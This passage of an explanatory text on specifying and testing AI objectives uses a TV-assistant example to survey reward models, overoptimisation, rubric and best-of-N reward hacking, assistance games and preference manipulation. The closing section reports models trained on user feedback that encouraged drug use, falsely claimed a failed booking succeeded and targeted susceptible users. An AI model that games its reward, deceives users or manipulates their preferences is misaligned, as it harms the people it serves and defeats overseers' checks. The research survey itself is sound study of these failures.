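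Another option is to keep a separate reward for each value and describe each person by the weights they give those values, as Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) do in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The designer can then change how much sleep counts, for example, without relearning what good sleep is. The weights are hard to learn when the values tend to rise and fall together, as happened in their simulation of drivers choosing routes.

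Hard constraints work well when the agent can check them exactly, as it can with a finishing time. Checking a constraint such as "nothing that would distress her" requires a learned model, and a wide search will find outputs that the model wrongly accepts. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) analyses an agent that draws N outputs, discards those that the constraint model rejects, and picks the highest-scoring one left. Suppose one output in 1,000 is unsafe, passes the check by mistake and outscores every safe one. The agent will pick such an output about 1% of the time if N is 10, and 63% of the time if N is 1,000.

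Developers who train on written principles usually turn them into a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. A language model marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is

R = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

If the viewer's rubric gives a weight of 3 to finishing by eleven, 2 to suiting her mood and 1 to being new to her, a suggestion that meets only the first and last scores 4/6 = 0.67. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) notes that rubrics are easier to interpret and control than a single overall rating. But the score is still a proxy. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the judge's score as the true reward plus the judge's biases plus noise, so an agent can raise the score by exploiting the biases.

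Benthall and Shekman list "transparent objective functions" and adequate requests for user input among the duties that scholars have suggested for AI assistants. Constraints and written principles are more transparent because the viewer can read them. Requests for input are easier to get right when the objective includes what the designer is unsure of. A designer can also combine forms. The evening assistant could have a finishing time that the viewer sets, a learned reward for choosing among the programmes that fit, and a probability distribution over anything that can't be determined from the log.

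### Training the reward model and then the agent

A reward model is usually a language model with an extra output that gives a number. For each comparison in which a rater preferred x to y, training adjusts the model to reduce the loss

loss = −log P(x over y) = log [ 1 + exp(−(R(x) − R(y))) ]

This is the Bradley-Terry model with b = 1. The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the preferred answer 1 point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point lower. Each adjustment raises R(x) and lowers R(y) in proportion to the probability that the reward model gave to the wrong answer. That probability is 27% in the first case and 73% in the second, so training concentrates on the pairs that the reward model gets wrong.

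In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) also describe a max-margin loss, max(0, M − (R(x) − R(y))), which ignores a pair once the preferred answer x scores at least M higher than y. They give extra weight to pairs that the model gets wrong or scores almost equally, since these rule out more of the reward functions that would otherwise fit. The extra weight is risky with human data, because raters will have labelled some of these pairs by mistake.

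The designer then freezes the reward model and trains the agent's policy against it. In the loop that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the policy produces a response, the reward model scores it, and a frozen copy of the starting policy supplies a penalty for drifting away. The policy is trained to maximise

average R(y) − λ × KL

KL = sum over responses y of π(y) × log [ π(y) / π₀(y) ]

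where π is the new policy and π₀ the starting one. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the new one favours responses that the old one rarely gave. The penalty is there because the reward model learned from responses like those of the starting policy, and its scores for very different ones are guesses. The policy that maximises this objective gives each response a probability proportional to

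π₀(y) × exp(R(y) / λ)

so a small λ lets the reward override the starting policy.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of how this can go wrong, using three possible responses. In a version adapted to the viewer, the starting policy suggests a good drama on 49% of evenings, a fair documentary on 49% and a flashy talent show on 2%. The true rewards for these programmes are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The learned reward is 60% true reward and 40% a spurious feature, such as an exciting trailer. If only the talent show has that feature, at full strength, the learned rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64.

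| Policy | Drama, documentary, talent show | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 49%, 49%, 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| λ = 0.1 | 78%, 13%, 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| λ = 0.02 | 14%, 0%, 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

A designer who checked the reward model on the starting policy's suggestions would find little wrong with it, because it ranks the drama above the documentary and the policy rarely suggests the talent show. Moderate optimisation improves the viewer's evenings, but strong optimisation gives her the talent show most nights and leaves her worse off than before training.

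### What happens to anything the objective leaves out

The talent show did well because the reward model had learned something false. An objective can also do harm when everything in it is correct but it leaves something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and an agent whose objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another.

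Suppose the viewer has ten hours between 8:30 pm and 6:30 am. She spends x of them viewing and y resting, and her true utility is √x + √y. The assistant's objective counts only x.

| Hours viewing | Hours resting | Assistant's objective | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

Optimising the incomplete objective helps her at first. At two hours of viewing, a little more is worth twice as much to her as the same amount of rest. At five hours the two are worth the same. Every further hour leaves her worse off, although the assistant's objective keeps rising at the same rate.

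Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such a fall can have no limit. Their theorem assumes that utility rises with every attribute, as does the use of limited resources, and that the agent eventually pushes its objective as high as it can go. It then needs two further conditions:

- For any level of utility, the states that are both possible and at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
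- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Under these conditions, for any level of utility the designer names, the agent ends up below it if the omitted attribute's lowest possible value is low enough. This holds whichever attributes the objective counts, as long as the objective rises with them.

The ten-hour example satisfies the first condition but not the second. Rest can't fall below zero, so the viewer's utility never drops below 3.16. The theorem is therefore most worrying for attributes that can keep getting worse, such as debts or damage to health. It is much less worrying if the agent has little power over the omitted attributes or stops optimising early. A designer can list what the objective omits and ask how bad each item could become.

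Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider two remedies. The first is for the agent to keep every omitted attribute exactly as it was. Any gain on its objective is then a real gain, but it is hard to hold constant a long list of things that nobody has written down. The second is to keep changing the objective so that it always includes what currently matters most to the person. In the example, someone would have to add rest once viewing reached five hours. This second remedy works only if the agent changes the world slowly enough for people to react and doesn't waste resources.

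### How much overoptimisation researchers have measured

Overoptimisation occurs when a policy's score on the proxy keeps rising while its true performance falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made an early systematic measurement of this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons for training and checking smaller proxy models. They then optimised against the proxies while tracking the gold score.

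They used reinforcement learning and also best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score followed

best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

where α and β depend on the proxy model and the amount of data. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n score rises to a peak of 1.25 at d = 2.5, when n is about 1,400, and then declines. Larger proxy models and more data gave higher gold scores. In their setup the KL penalty acted like early stopping. It kept the policy closer to its starting point, but the gold score at any given distance was no better than without it.

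Random noise in the proxy can't explain the decline. Suppose the noise is independent of the true reward, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. A response that scores 4 points above average on the proxy is then, on average, 2 points above average in true reward. Optimising the proxy therefore improves the true reward by less than the proxy score indicates, but never makes it worse. A falling gold score suggests that the proxy has systematic errors, which the policy learns to exploit. For example, *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) found a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

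The problem affects more than one training method. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same kind of curve in methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for certain ways of selecting among responses, the true reward changes direction at most once as optimisation strengthens. A designer using these methods who finds a peak therefore doesn't need to look for a second one.

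More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit on how much true reward any policy can gain:

gain ≤ σ × √( 2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Here σ is how much true rewards vary between responses, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of K and the logarithm sets the limit, so the allowed divergence should grow with the logarithm of M. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of KL.

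They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score each proxy achieved closely followed the square root of log M, with R² between 0.95 and 0.99. If the gain were exactly proportional to the square root of log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the gain by only 40%. A plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest proxy models, so the evidence is stronger for sharply diminishing returns than for the exact formula.

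Rubrics have the same weakness as learned rewards. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained models on medical and science rubrics using a weaker judge. Every 20 steps, both that judge and a stronger one graded the models on new questions. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. The stronger judge may be biased too, but a fixed bias would shift all its scores equally, so it couldn't explain the decline.

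Their remedy is to leave out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that no criterion is a permanent target. For the largest model, leaving out about half the criteria raised the score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions and from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions. Scores still fell after their peak. Leaving out criteria makes the rubric harder to exploit, but it doesn't supply any that the rubric lacks.

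Mahmoud and colleagues separate the judge's errors from the rubric's omissions. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and measured the share that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine with a weak training judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one. A common mistake was accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

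Better judging didn't solve the second problem. Models grading by the rubric preferred the policy trained with the strong judge, but models grading overall quality without a rubric preferred the policy from before training. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for what they included, so the loss of accuracy and brevity resembles the viewer's loss of rest in the ten-hour example.

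The damage can be large. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal reasoning lost 43 percentage points of accuracy on 320 held-out examples while its proxy reward rose. Its answers became longer, with more citations and legal jargon. But most of these experiments continued optimising well past the point where performance peaked, to study the decline. Up to that point, training against an imperfect reward usually helped.

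### Why a proxy that can't be hacked is so rare

A designer might hope to find a proxy that is safe however hard the agent optimises it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

true value of π < true value of π′, and proxy value of π > proxy value of π′

A proxy is unhackable if it never scores a worse policy above a better one. Switching to a policy with a higher proxy score then can't make things worse, though the proxy may give two policies the same score when one is better.

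In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room has a true value of 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning just the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot cleans each room fully or not at all.

Allowing the robot to act at random removes this safety. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, on 60% of days, and another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic on 50% of days. The proxy scores them 0.6 and 0.5, but their true values are 0.6 and 1.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates their theorem precisely. If the available policies include every small variation on some policy, two rewards that each distinguish between policies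 are unhackable only if they rank all the available policies identically. This holds because a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it does each thing. Unless two such sums always rise and fall together, some small change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other.

When the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies exist, except in one degenerate case that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* identifies. A designer is therefore more likely to find a safe proxy if the assistant chooses among ten tested routines than if it invents its own.

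The definition is very strict, since a single pair of policies ranked in the wrong order makes a proxy hackable, even if the agent would never come near either policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a looser definition, in which a proxy that correlates with the true reward under a reference policy is hackable only if fully optimising it gives a worse result than the reference policy. In the talent-show example, light optimisation would pass that test but strong optimisation would fail it. The looser definition is more useful for most designers because it tests whether the agent would leave the person worse off than before.

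### Treating the written reward as evidence

The remaining designs accept that the objective is wrong somewhere and keep a record of where it might be. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the reward that a designer writes as evidence about what the designer wants, much as IRL treats behaviour. They assume that a designer tends to write rewards that work well in the settings the designer had in mind. With w for the true weights and φ for the average feature counts that the written reward produces in those settings,

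P(w | written reward) is proportional to P(w) × exp(b × w · φ) / Z(w)

where b measures how good the designer is at writing rewards, and Z(w) adds up the same exponential over all the rewards that the designer could have written.

Suppose the designer tested the evening assistant only on films and series, and the service later adds live gambling shows. The written reward gives gambling a weight of zero. The assistant would have behaved the same way in the tests whether the true reward treated gambling as harmless or terrible, so the written reward gives no reason to favour either possibility. An agent that took the zero literally might put on a gambling show, while one that used the formula would treat its objective as unreliable for such shows.

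Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot whose designer had written a reward for grass, dirt and targets but never considered lava. When a new map contained lava, a robot that followed the reward exactly as written drove through it, while one that combined inverse reward design with cautious planning went around.

Pessimistic optimisation is a cautious rule that picks the policy with the highest worst-case reward across the plausible reward functions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes such methods as penalising regions where the estimate is less trustworthy. A simple version trains several reward models and judges each option by the lowest score it receives. If five models score a familiar drama 6, 6, 7, 6 and 7 and an unfamiliar show 10, 10, 9, 8 and 1, averaging would favour the show, by 7.6 to 6.4, but this method picks the drama because its lowest score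 is 6 and the show's is 1.

Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 proof that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward can fail where a pessimistic one succeeds, provided the data cover the right responses. But pessimism may mean the viewer never sees an unfamiliar show she would have loved. And if all five models learned from the same comparisons, they may share a mistake, such as overrating long answers, and all give similar scores that are too high.

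### Assistance games

An assistance game makes learning about the reward part of the agent's task. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes a person and an assistant who act in the same environment and share one reward function, which only the person knows at the start. The assistant has to infer it from what the person does. Ordinary preference training rewards the assistant for high ratings, so it can gain by fooling the rater. An assistance game removes that incentive by scoring the assistant on the true reward, which also gives it a reason to ask questions.

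Until recently, researchers had solved such games only when there were about 20 possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals in the video game Minecraft, where the assistant helps someone build a house without seeing the plan. Their algorithm predicts what the person will do and what will earn reward, then plans ahead using both predictions. A simulated person completed 71% of the house with 200 building actions when working alone, and 80% with 158 when the assistant helped. An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method gave almost no help, mainly because it learned that placing blocks without knowing the plan was usually a mistake.

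Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. When a player removed a block from a wall that was too high, the assistant inferred the right height and removed the other blocks above it.

A person's best interests are harder to learn than the plan of a house, because the person may not know them. The Minecraft player can see the plan, and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) likewise defines the game so that the human knows the objective. If the viewer doesn't know how much sleep she needs, the assistant can learn what she believes is good for her but not whether she is right. The paper also notes that what the assistant learns from an action depends on the person's whole policy, including what they would have done otherwise. If the assistant assumes that she stops a film only when she dislikes it, it will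 misread the nights when she stops because she is tired. Laidlaw and colleagues agree that an inaccurate model of the person could produce an assistant that performs poorly with real people.

### When to ask first

Suppose the viewer's recorder is full, and the assistant could delete an old series to make room for a new one. There is a 70% chance that she has finished with the old series, in which case deleting it is worth 10 to her, and a 30% chance that she wants to keep it, in which case deleting it is worth −40. Asking her has a value of −1.

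| Choice | She has finished (70%) | She wants to keep it (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | +10 | −40 | −5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, and delete it only if she has finished | +9 | −1 | 6 |

An agent that keeps only the most likely reward function acts as if she has definitely finished. It deletes the series expecting to gain 10, but deleting loses 5 on average. An agent that averages the two reward functions into one does nothing, which is safer but gains nothing. To find that asking is best, the agent has to work out what it would do after each answer, which requires keeping the two possibilities separate.

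With these payoffs, asking is the best choice whenever the chance that she has finished is between 10% and 97.5%. The best choice also depends on whether she can undo the deletion. If she could restore the series at a loss of only 2, deleting it straight away would be worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 6.4 on average, slightly more than asking.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built this calculation into language agents. Their method, REVOIR, works as follows:

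1. A language model proposes several things that the user might mean and weighs how well each fits the conversation.
2. The agent estimates the value of its best action now, including the value of any correction the user might make afterwards.
3. For possible questions, it simulates the user's answers and estimates how well it could act after each one, minus the cost of asking and answering.
4. It asks only if the best question is worth more than acting now.

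In a household planning test, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences. An agent trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also scored about 6 points higher than an agent that always asked. When users could easily correct a mistake, REVOIR often acted without asking, as it did with the restored series. Ordinary reasoning agents asked fewer questions the more they reasoned, whether or not asking would have helped. A language model simulated the users in these tests, so the results may not hold for people.

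A developer can also train an agent to consider the cost of questions. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) uses the reward

accuracy − α × number of questions − β × number of words

where someone has to choose α and β. If α is too high, the agent guesses, and if it is too low, the agent pesters the viewer until she stops answering carefully.

### If the true reward isn't among the hypotheses

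All these designs share a weakness. Uncertainty helps only if the agent considers the true reward possible. Suppose the viewer has finished the series but wants to keep it for a friend who is visiting next month. The agent has considered only "finished, so delete it" and "not finished, so keep it". It asks whether she has finished, she truthfully says yes, and it deletes the series, leaving her 40 worse off.

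Bayesian inference can't repair this, because a hypothesis with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. More evidence can make the problem worse, because the agent may grow more confident in the best of its wrong hypotheses and so less inclined to ask. This can also happen if the list of rewards is complete but the agent is wrong about how she makes mistakes. Pessimism over the plausible rewards fails too, because it guards only against rewards on the list.

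Inverse reward design needs such a list from the start. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) says it assumes only that the designer has a prior over true rewards and can feasibly compute the approximate result, but these are strong assumptions for the full range of human interests. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can list everything a user might mean, and that there may be no trustworthy prior. In REVOIR, the language model can propose new hypotheses during the conversation, which should catch common cases like the visiting friend but perhaps not unusual ones.

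A designer can reduce the harm from the omissions by having the agent ask broader questions, such as "Is there any reason to keep this series?", which let the viewer mention something the agent hadn't considered. The agent can also prefer actions that are easy to reverse. Moving the series to an archive would free almost as much space as deleting it, and would do her little harm if she later wanted it back, whatever her reason.

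## Testing the objective and updating it after deployment

The designer now has to test whether optimising the evening assistant's objective would benefit the viewer. Nobody can look up her true reward function, so no single test is decisive. The tests below are ordered roughly from least to most effort, and all figures about the viewer and other users are invented for illustration.

The first candidate is the maximum-entropy fit to her log, which adds 1.10 for each episode and subtracts 0.41 for each hour of lost sleep. Going to bed is worth 0 and watching one episode is worth 1.10. If she watches two, she loses an hour of sleep, so they are worth 2.20 − 0.41 = 1.79. An assistant that maximised this objective would offer her two episodes every night.

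### Held-out choices

The designer first sets aside part of the log, fits the objective to the rest and uses it to predict what she does on the held-out evenings. The fitted objective predicts that she goes straight to bed on 10% of evenings, watches one episode on 30% and watches two on 60%. If the held-out evenings show about the same proportions, the objective passes. This rules out some crude errors, but the held-out evenings had the same alarm and autoplay as the others, and a bad habit is as easy to predict as a good one, so passing doesn't show that the objective matches her best interests.

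Reward models for language can pass this test and still train bad agents. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two reward models that scored within 0.6 points of each other on three standard tests, using each to train the same language model. Reward rose steadily in both training runs, but the language model's quality kept improving in one and collapsed in the other. The worse reward model more often made the right choice for a wrong reason, such as preferring a kind reply because it had bullet points. On one test, this happened in 59% of its correct choices, against 40% for the better one. Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of the reference reasons and judged whether the reward models' reasons matched them, so these percentages partly measure agreement with Gemini.

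A reward model can have a small average error on test data while an agent trained on it does badly, as in the talent-show example. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a low enough test error guarantees a good policy, but that for any fixed error there are realistic datasets on which the agent can still do badly. Similar problems persist when training penalises the agent for moving away from its starting policy. The designer should therefore also check the reward model on what the trained agent produces.

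### Changed settings

Next, the designer tests the objective in circumstances that the log didn't cover. With the viewer's agreement, the assistant turns autoplay off for 20 holiday evenings and 20 working nights. On holiday she can sleep in, so she doesn't lose sleep by watching a second episode. The objective predicts that she will watch two episodes on 69% of those evenings, and she does on 14 of the 20. It has no term for autoplay, so it predicts 60% for the working nights, but she watches two on only 7 of the 20. If the true rate were 60%, the chance of 7 or fewer would be about 2%.

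She apparently does like a second episode when it doesn't cut into her sleep, so the fault is probably in the weight on sleep. On the other 13 working nights she watched one episode 10 times and went straight to bed 3 times. Refitting to these 20 nights gives 1.20 per episode and −1.56 per hour of sleep lost. That makes one episode worth 1.20 and two worth 0.85, so the recommendation changes to one episode. But ten nights against seven is weak evidence that one episode is better, so the designer should treat the new weights as a second candidate.

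We can't use the holiday evenings to choose between the candidates, because the new weights predict two episodes on 72% of them, almost the same share as the old weights. Passing a test in one new setting is evidence only about settings that differ from the log in the same way.

McKinney, Duan and colleagues show in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that a learned reward can fail when someone reuses it to train a new agent from scratch. A designer can check for this by freezing the reward and training a new agent on it, preferably with a different algorithm.

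### Other accounts of how she chooses

Both fits assume the Boltzmann rule. The designer can test how much the results depend on this assumption by refitting the original log with a different model, in which the principal sometimes starts a second episode on impulse, before thinking about it.

Over 100 evenings, she finished a first episode on 90 and went on to a second on 60. If impulse took over on a fifth of those 90 evenings, it accounts for 18 of the second episodes. She decided for herself on the other 72 evenings and continued on 42 of them, so two episodes still look better. If impulse took over on half of the 90, she decided for herself on 45 evenings and continued on only 15, so one episode looks better. The conclusion changes when the share of evenings ruled by impulse passes a third, but the log fits any share from zero to two thirds equally well. If impulse works only through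 autoplay, the working nights without autoplay put the share at about 43%.

The designer should report that threshold of a third, because it shows what the recommendation depends on. If every account had led to the same recommendation, the objective would have passed, though all the accounts could still share an error. Skalse and Abate cite a 2020 study that found that a wrong assumption about the options a person had can be catastrophic. For example, if the viewer can't find the stop button in the dark, the designer can infer little about what the viewer wants from the fact that she watched another episode.

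### The distance between two rewards

The designer now has two candidates and needs to know how much it matters which one the assistant uses. Subtracting one set of numbers from the other can mislead. Doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot without changing which policies are best, while two tiny rewards with opposite signs are numerically close and rank every pair of policies in opposite orders. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, propose a family of measures that avoid both problems in three steps:

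1. Canonicalise: remove the differences that can't affect the ranking of policies, namely potential shaping and S′-redistribution. One way is to replace each reward R(s,a,s′) with the average over next states of R(s,a,s′) − V(s) + discount × V(s′), where V is the value of a state under some fixed policy, such as acting at random.
2. Normalise: divide the result by its overall size, so that multiplying a reward by a positive number makes no difference.
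3. Measure the distance between the two results.

If each evening is independent of the others, the first step subtracts the average of the three rewards from each one. The second step divides the results by the square root of the sum of their squares.

| | Bed | One episode | Two episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 0 | 1.10 | 1.79 |
| After steps 1 and 2 | −0.75 | 0.11 | 0.65 |
| Second candidate | 0 | 1.20 | 0.85 |
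| After steps 1 and 2 | −0.78 | 0.59 | 0.19 |

The straight-line distance between the two adjusted rows is 0.67. A distance of 0 would mean the rewards rank all policies identically, and 2 would mean they are exact opposites. Both candidate rewards rank going straight to bed last but differ in what they rank first.

The distance limits how much harm a mix-up can do. Suppose an agent moves from policy π₁ to a policy π₂ that the second reward scores at least as high. Judged by the first reward,

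loss from the move ≤ U × (value of best policy − value of worst policy) × distance

where U is a constant that doesn't depend on the two rewards. Skalse and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so a large distance means that some such move would do real damage. They compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.86 for a STARC measure and 0.78 for each of two earlier measures. In a continuous robot task, sampling error put two equivalent rewards 0.90 apart when the true distance was 0, though the measure still ranked the alternatives sensibly.

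The distance between two rewards depends on the environment. In the toy version of the viewer's week, she dislikes being tired under one reward and dislikes late nights under the other. The distance between them is 0 as long as late nights make her tired, but 2 on a holiday when they don't. The designer should therefore measure the distance in every setting where the assistant will work. A distance of 0 shows only that the two rewards agree with each other, and both could be far from what is good for her. A researcher can measure how far off an estimate is only in simulations, where the true reward is known.

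### Evidence that training did not use

The viewer's judgement the next day can help decide between the candidates. For two months, the assistant asks her each morning whether she is glad about how she spent the previous evening. She says yes after 80% of the evenings with one episode and 45% of those with two. This result fits the second candidate and counts against the first.

Agreement between sources is reassuring only to the extent that they are independent. OpenAI's test of its GPT-4o update, for example, measured approval, which the training had also rewarded. The viewer's morning answers come from outside the training data, but she may just say what sounds sensible. She may also watch two episodes mainly after bad days and wake up unhappy for reasons unrelated to the episodes. To rule out the second possibility, the designer has to assign the evenings at random.

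### Trials on later outcomes

A randomised trial compares people who got the assistant with similar people who didn't. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70% in the share who are glad about their evening, at the usual 5% significance level, the trial needs about 7.84 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² = 353 people per group. The company recruits 1,200 users and randomly assigns them to no assistant, an assistant with the first objective or an assistant with the second. After eight weeks, it asks each user about the previous evening.

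| Group (400 people each) | Glad about the evening |
|---|---|
| No assistant | 62% |
| First objective | 61% |
| Second objective | 70% |

The second objective beats having no assistant by 8 points, with a margin of error of about 7. The first does no better than no assistant, so the company withdraws it. The second would be ready for release, except that it appears to do worse among night-shift workers, 45% of whom were glad with it, compared with 60% with no assistant. Each group had only 40 night-shift workers, too few to be sure of the difference, but the possible harm is large. The company therefore releases the second objective only to people who work days, and revises it for shift workers by measuring bedtime against each person's own alarm.

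The timing of a trial's measurements also matters. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) found that three five-minute conversations with a chatbot improved people's mood at the time. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of the companion service Character.AI for about a year, and found that sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. The two results don't contradict each other, since the products and the users differed. The second study also wasn't randomised, so people whose lives were getting worse may have turned to a companion more. Only 439 of its 1,182 participants returned, though it corrected statistically for the dropouts.

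*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week randomised trial of a well-being app for students, designed to test whether the app improved well-being, protected against a decline, or both. Researchers can detect protection against a decline only by comparing users with a control group. If students usually feel worse as exams approach, an app that kept their well-being steady would otherwise appear to have no effect.

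The company's trial leaves two doubts about the second objective. Eight weeks may be too short for some harms to appear, and people may be more satisfied because the assistant has changed what they want.

### Tracing a failure to its step

A failed test is most useful when it shows which step to redo.

| Step | What went wrong | Symptom | Test most likely to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal and target | The objective counts minutes watched | The agent scores well and people sleep badly | Trial on later outcomes |
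| Evidence | Autoplay or promotion produced the choices | Predictions fail once the designer changes what people see | Changed settings |
| Inference | Several rewards fit, or the choice model is wrong | Equally good fits recommend different evenings | Refitting under other choice models, then STARC |
| Aggregation | A mild majority outweighs a desperate minority | The average improves while one group loses | Trial results for each group |
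| Encoding | The objective omits something, or the agent exploits an error in it | Reward rises while other measures fall | Independent evidence on the trained agent's output |
| After release | People's circumstances change, or the agent changes the people | Predictions drift, or satisfaction rises as people drop earlier goals | Repeated tests against a group without the agent |

Different faults can produce the same symptom. For example, people may sleep badly because the objective ignores sleep or because the designer misread the log. Running the easiest tests first narrows down the causes.

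### When the agent can change the person

An objective that passes every test before deployment may become wrong when the person's circumstances change. If the viewer starts a job that begins at ten, an agent with a fixed objective will keep sending her to bed for an alarm she no longer sets. Updating the objective with new data about her would correct this. But the agent could then also score higher on the objective by changing her so that she is easier to please.

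*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by giving a person a different reward function for each state of mind and letting the agent's actions affect which state comes next. In the paper's example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but seeing them would turn him into someone who does. The first one he sees scores −100 under his original reward function, and each later one scores +100 under his new one. The total is positive by the third, so an agent that maximises his reward as he feels it at each moment will turn him into someone who wants to see them.

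Letting Bob's original self judge everything doesn't solve the problem either. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the designer learns his reward, the agent will keep him believing in them, even if he starts to change his mind. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement counts.

| Rule | Who judges | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person as they are at each moment | Rewards making them easier to please |
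| Final | The person they end up as | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial | The person they were at the start | Locks in early views |
| Natural shifts | The person they would have become without the agent | Gives up on helping them to improve on that |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, but the agent may not alter how they change | Often leaves the agent little to do |
| Myopic | The person now, one step at a time | Weakens the agent and still allows clickbait |
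| Privileged | One version that the designer declares correct | The designer has to justify the choice |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every version they could become | Often permits only doing nothing |

The last rule allows a policy only if every possible self finds it at least as good as having no agent. Showing the viewer when an episode will end probably passes, since neither her evening self nor her morning self has a reason to object. Locking the screen at eleven fails if her evening self would rather have no assistant than one that locks the screen. The rule is too strict to apply to a whole service, but it is a good way to find features that need no further argument.

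Carroll and colleagues also note that the same mathematics can describe manipulation or a good education, depending on how it is interpreted. If the assistant gradually gives the viewer a taste for documentaries, no formula can determine whether that influence was legitimate. They remain cautiously hopeful because people manage to help one another acceptably without having settled which of a person's changing preferences should count.

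Influence is easier to measure than to judge. Carroll and colleagues define it as any difference from how the person's preferences would have developed if the agent had done nothing. The company can estimate this difference using the trial group that has no assistant. If the wish for late nights rises by 12 points over six months among users whose assistant keeps learning, and by 3 points in the group without one, about 9 points are due to the assistant. The company can then ask users what they think of the change and compare their answers with what they said they wanted at the start. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) uses related experiments on policy, finance and health in three countries. It measures how conversations with an AI change people's beliefs and behaviour, with real stakes, and how often the model uses manipulative tactics.

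### Training on users' reactions

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The models learned to encourage drug use when a user wanted encouragement, and to claim that a failed booking had gone through. When only 2% of simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, the models learned to recognise those users, encouraged only them, and behaved properly with everyone else.

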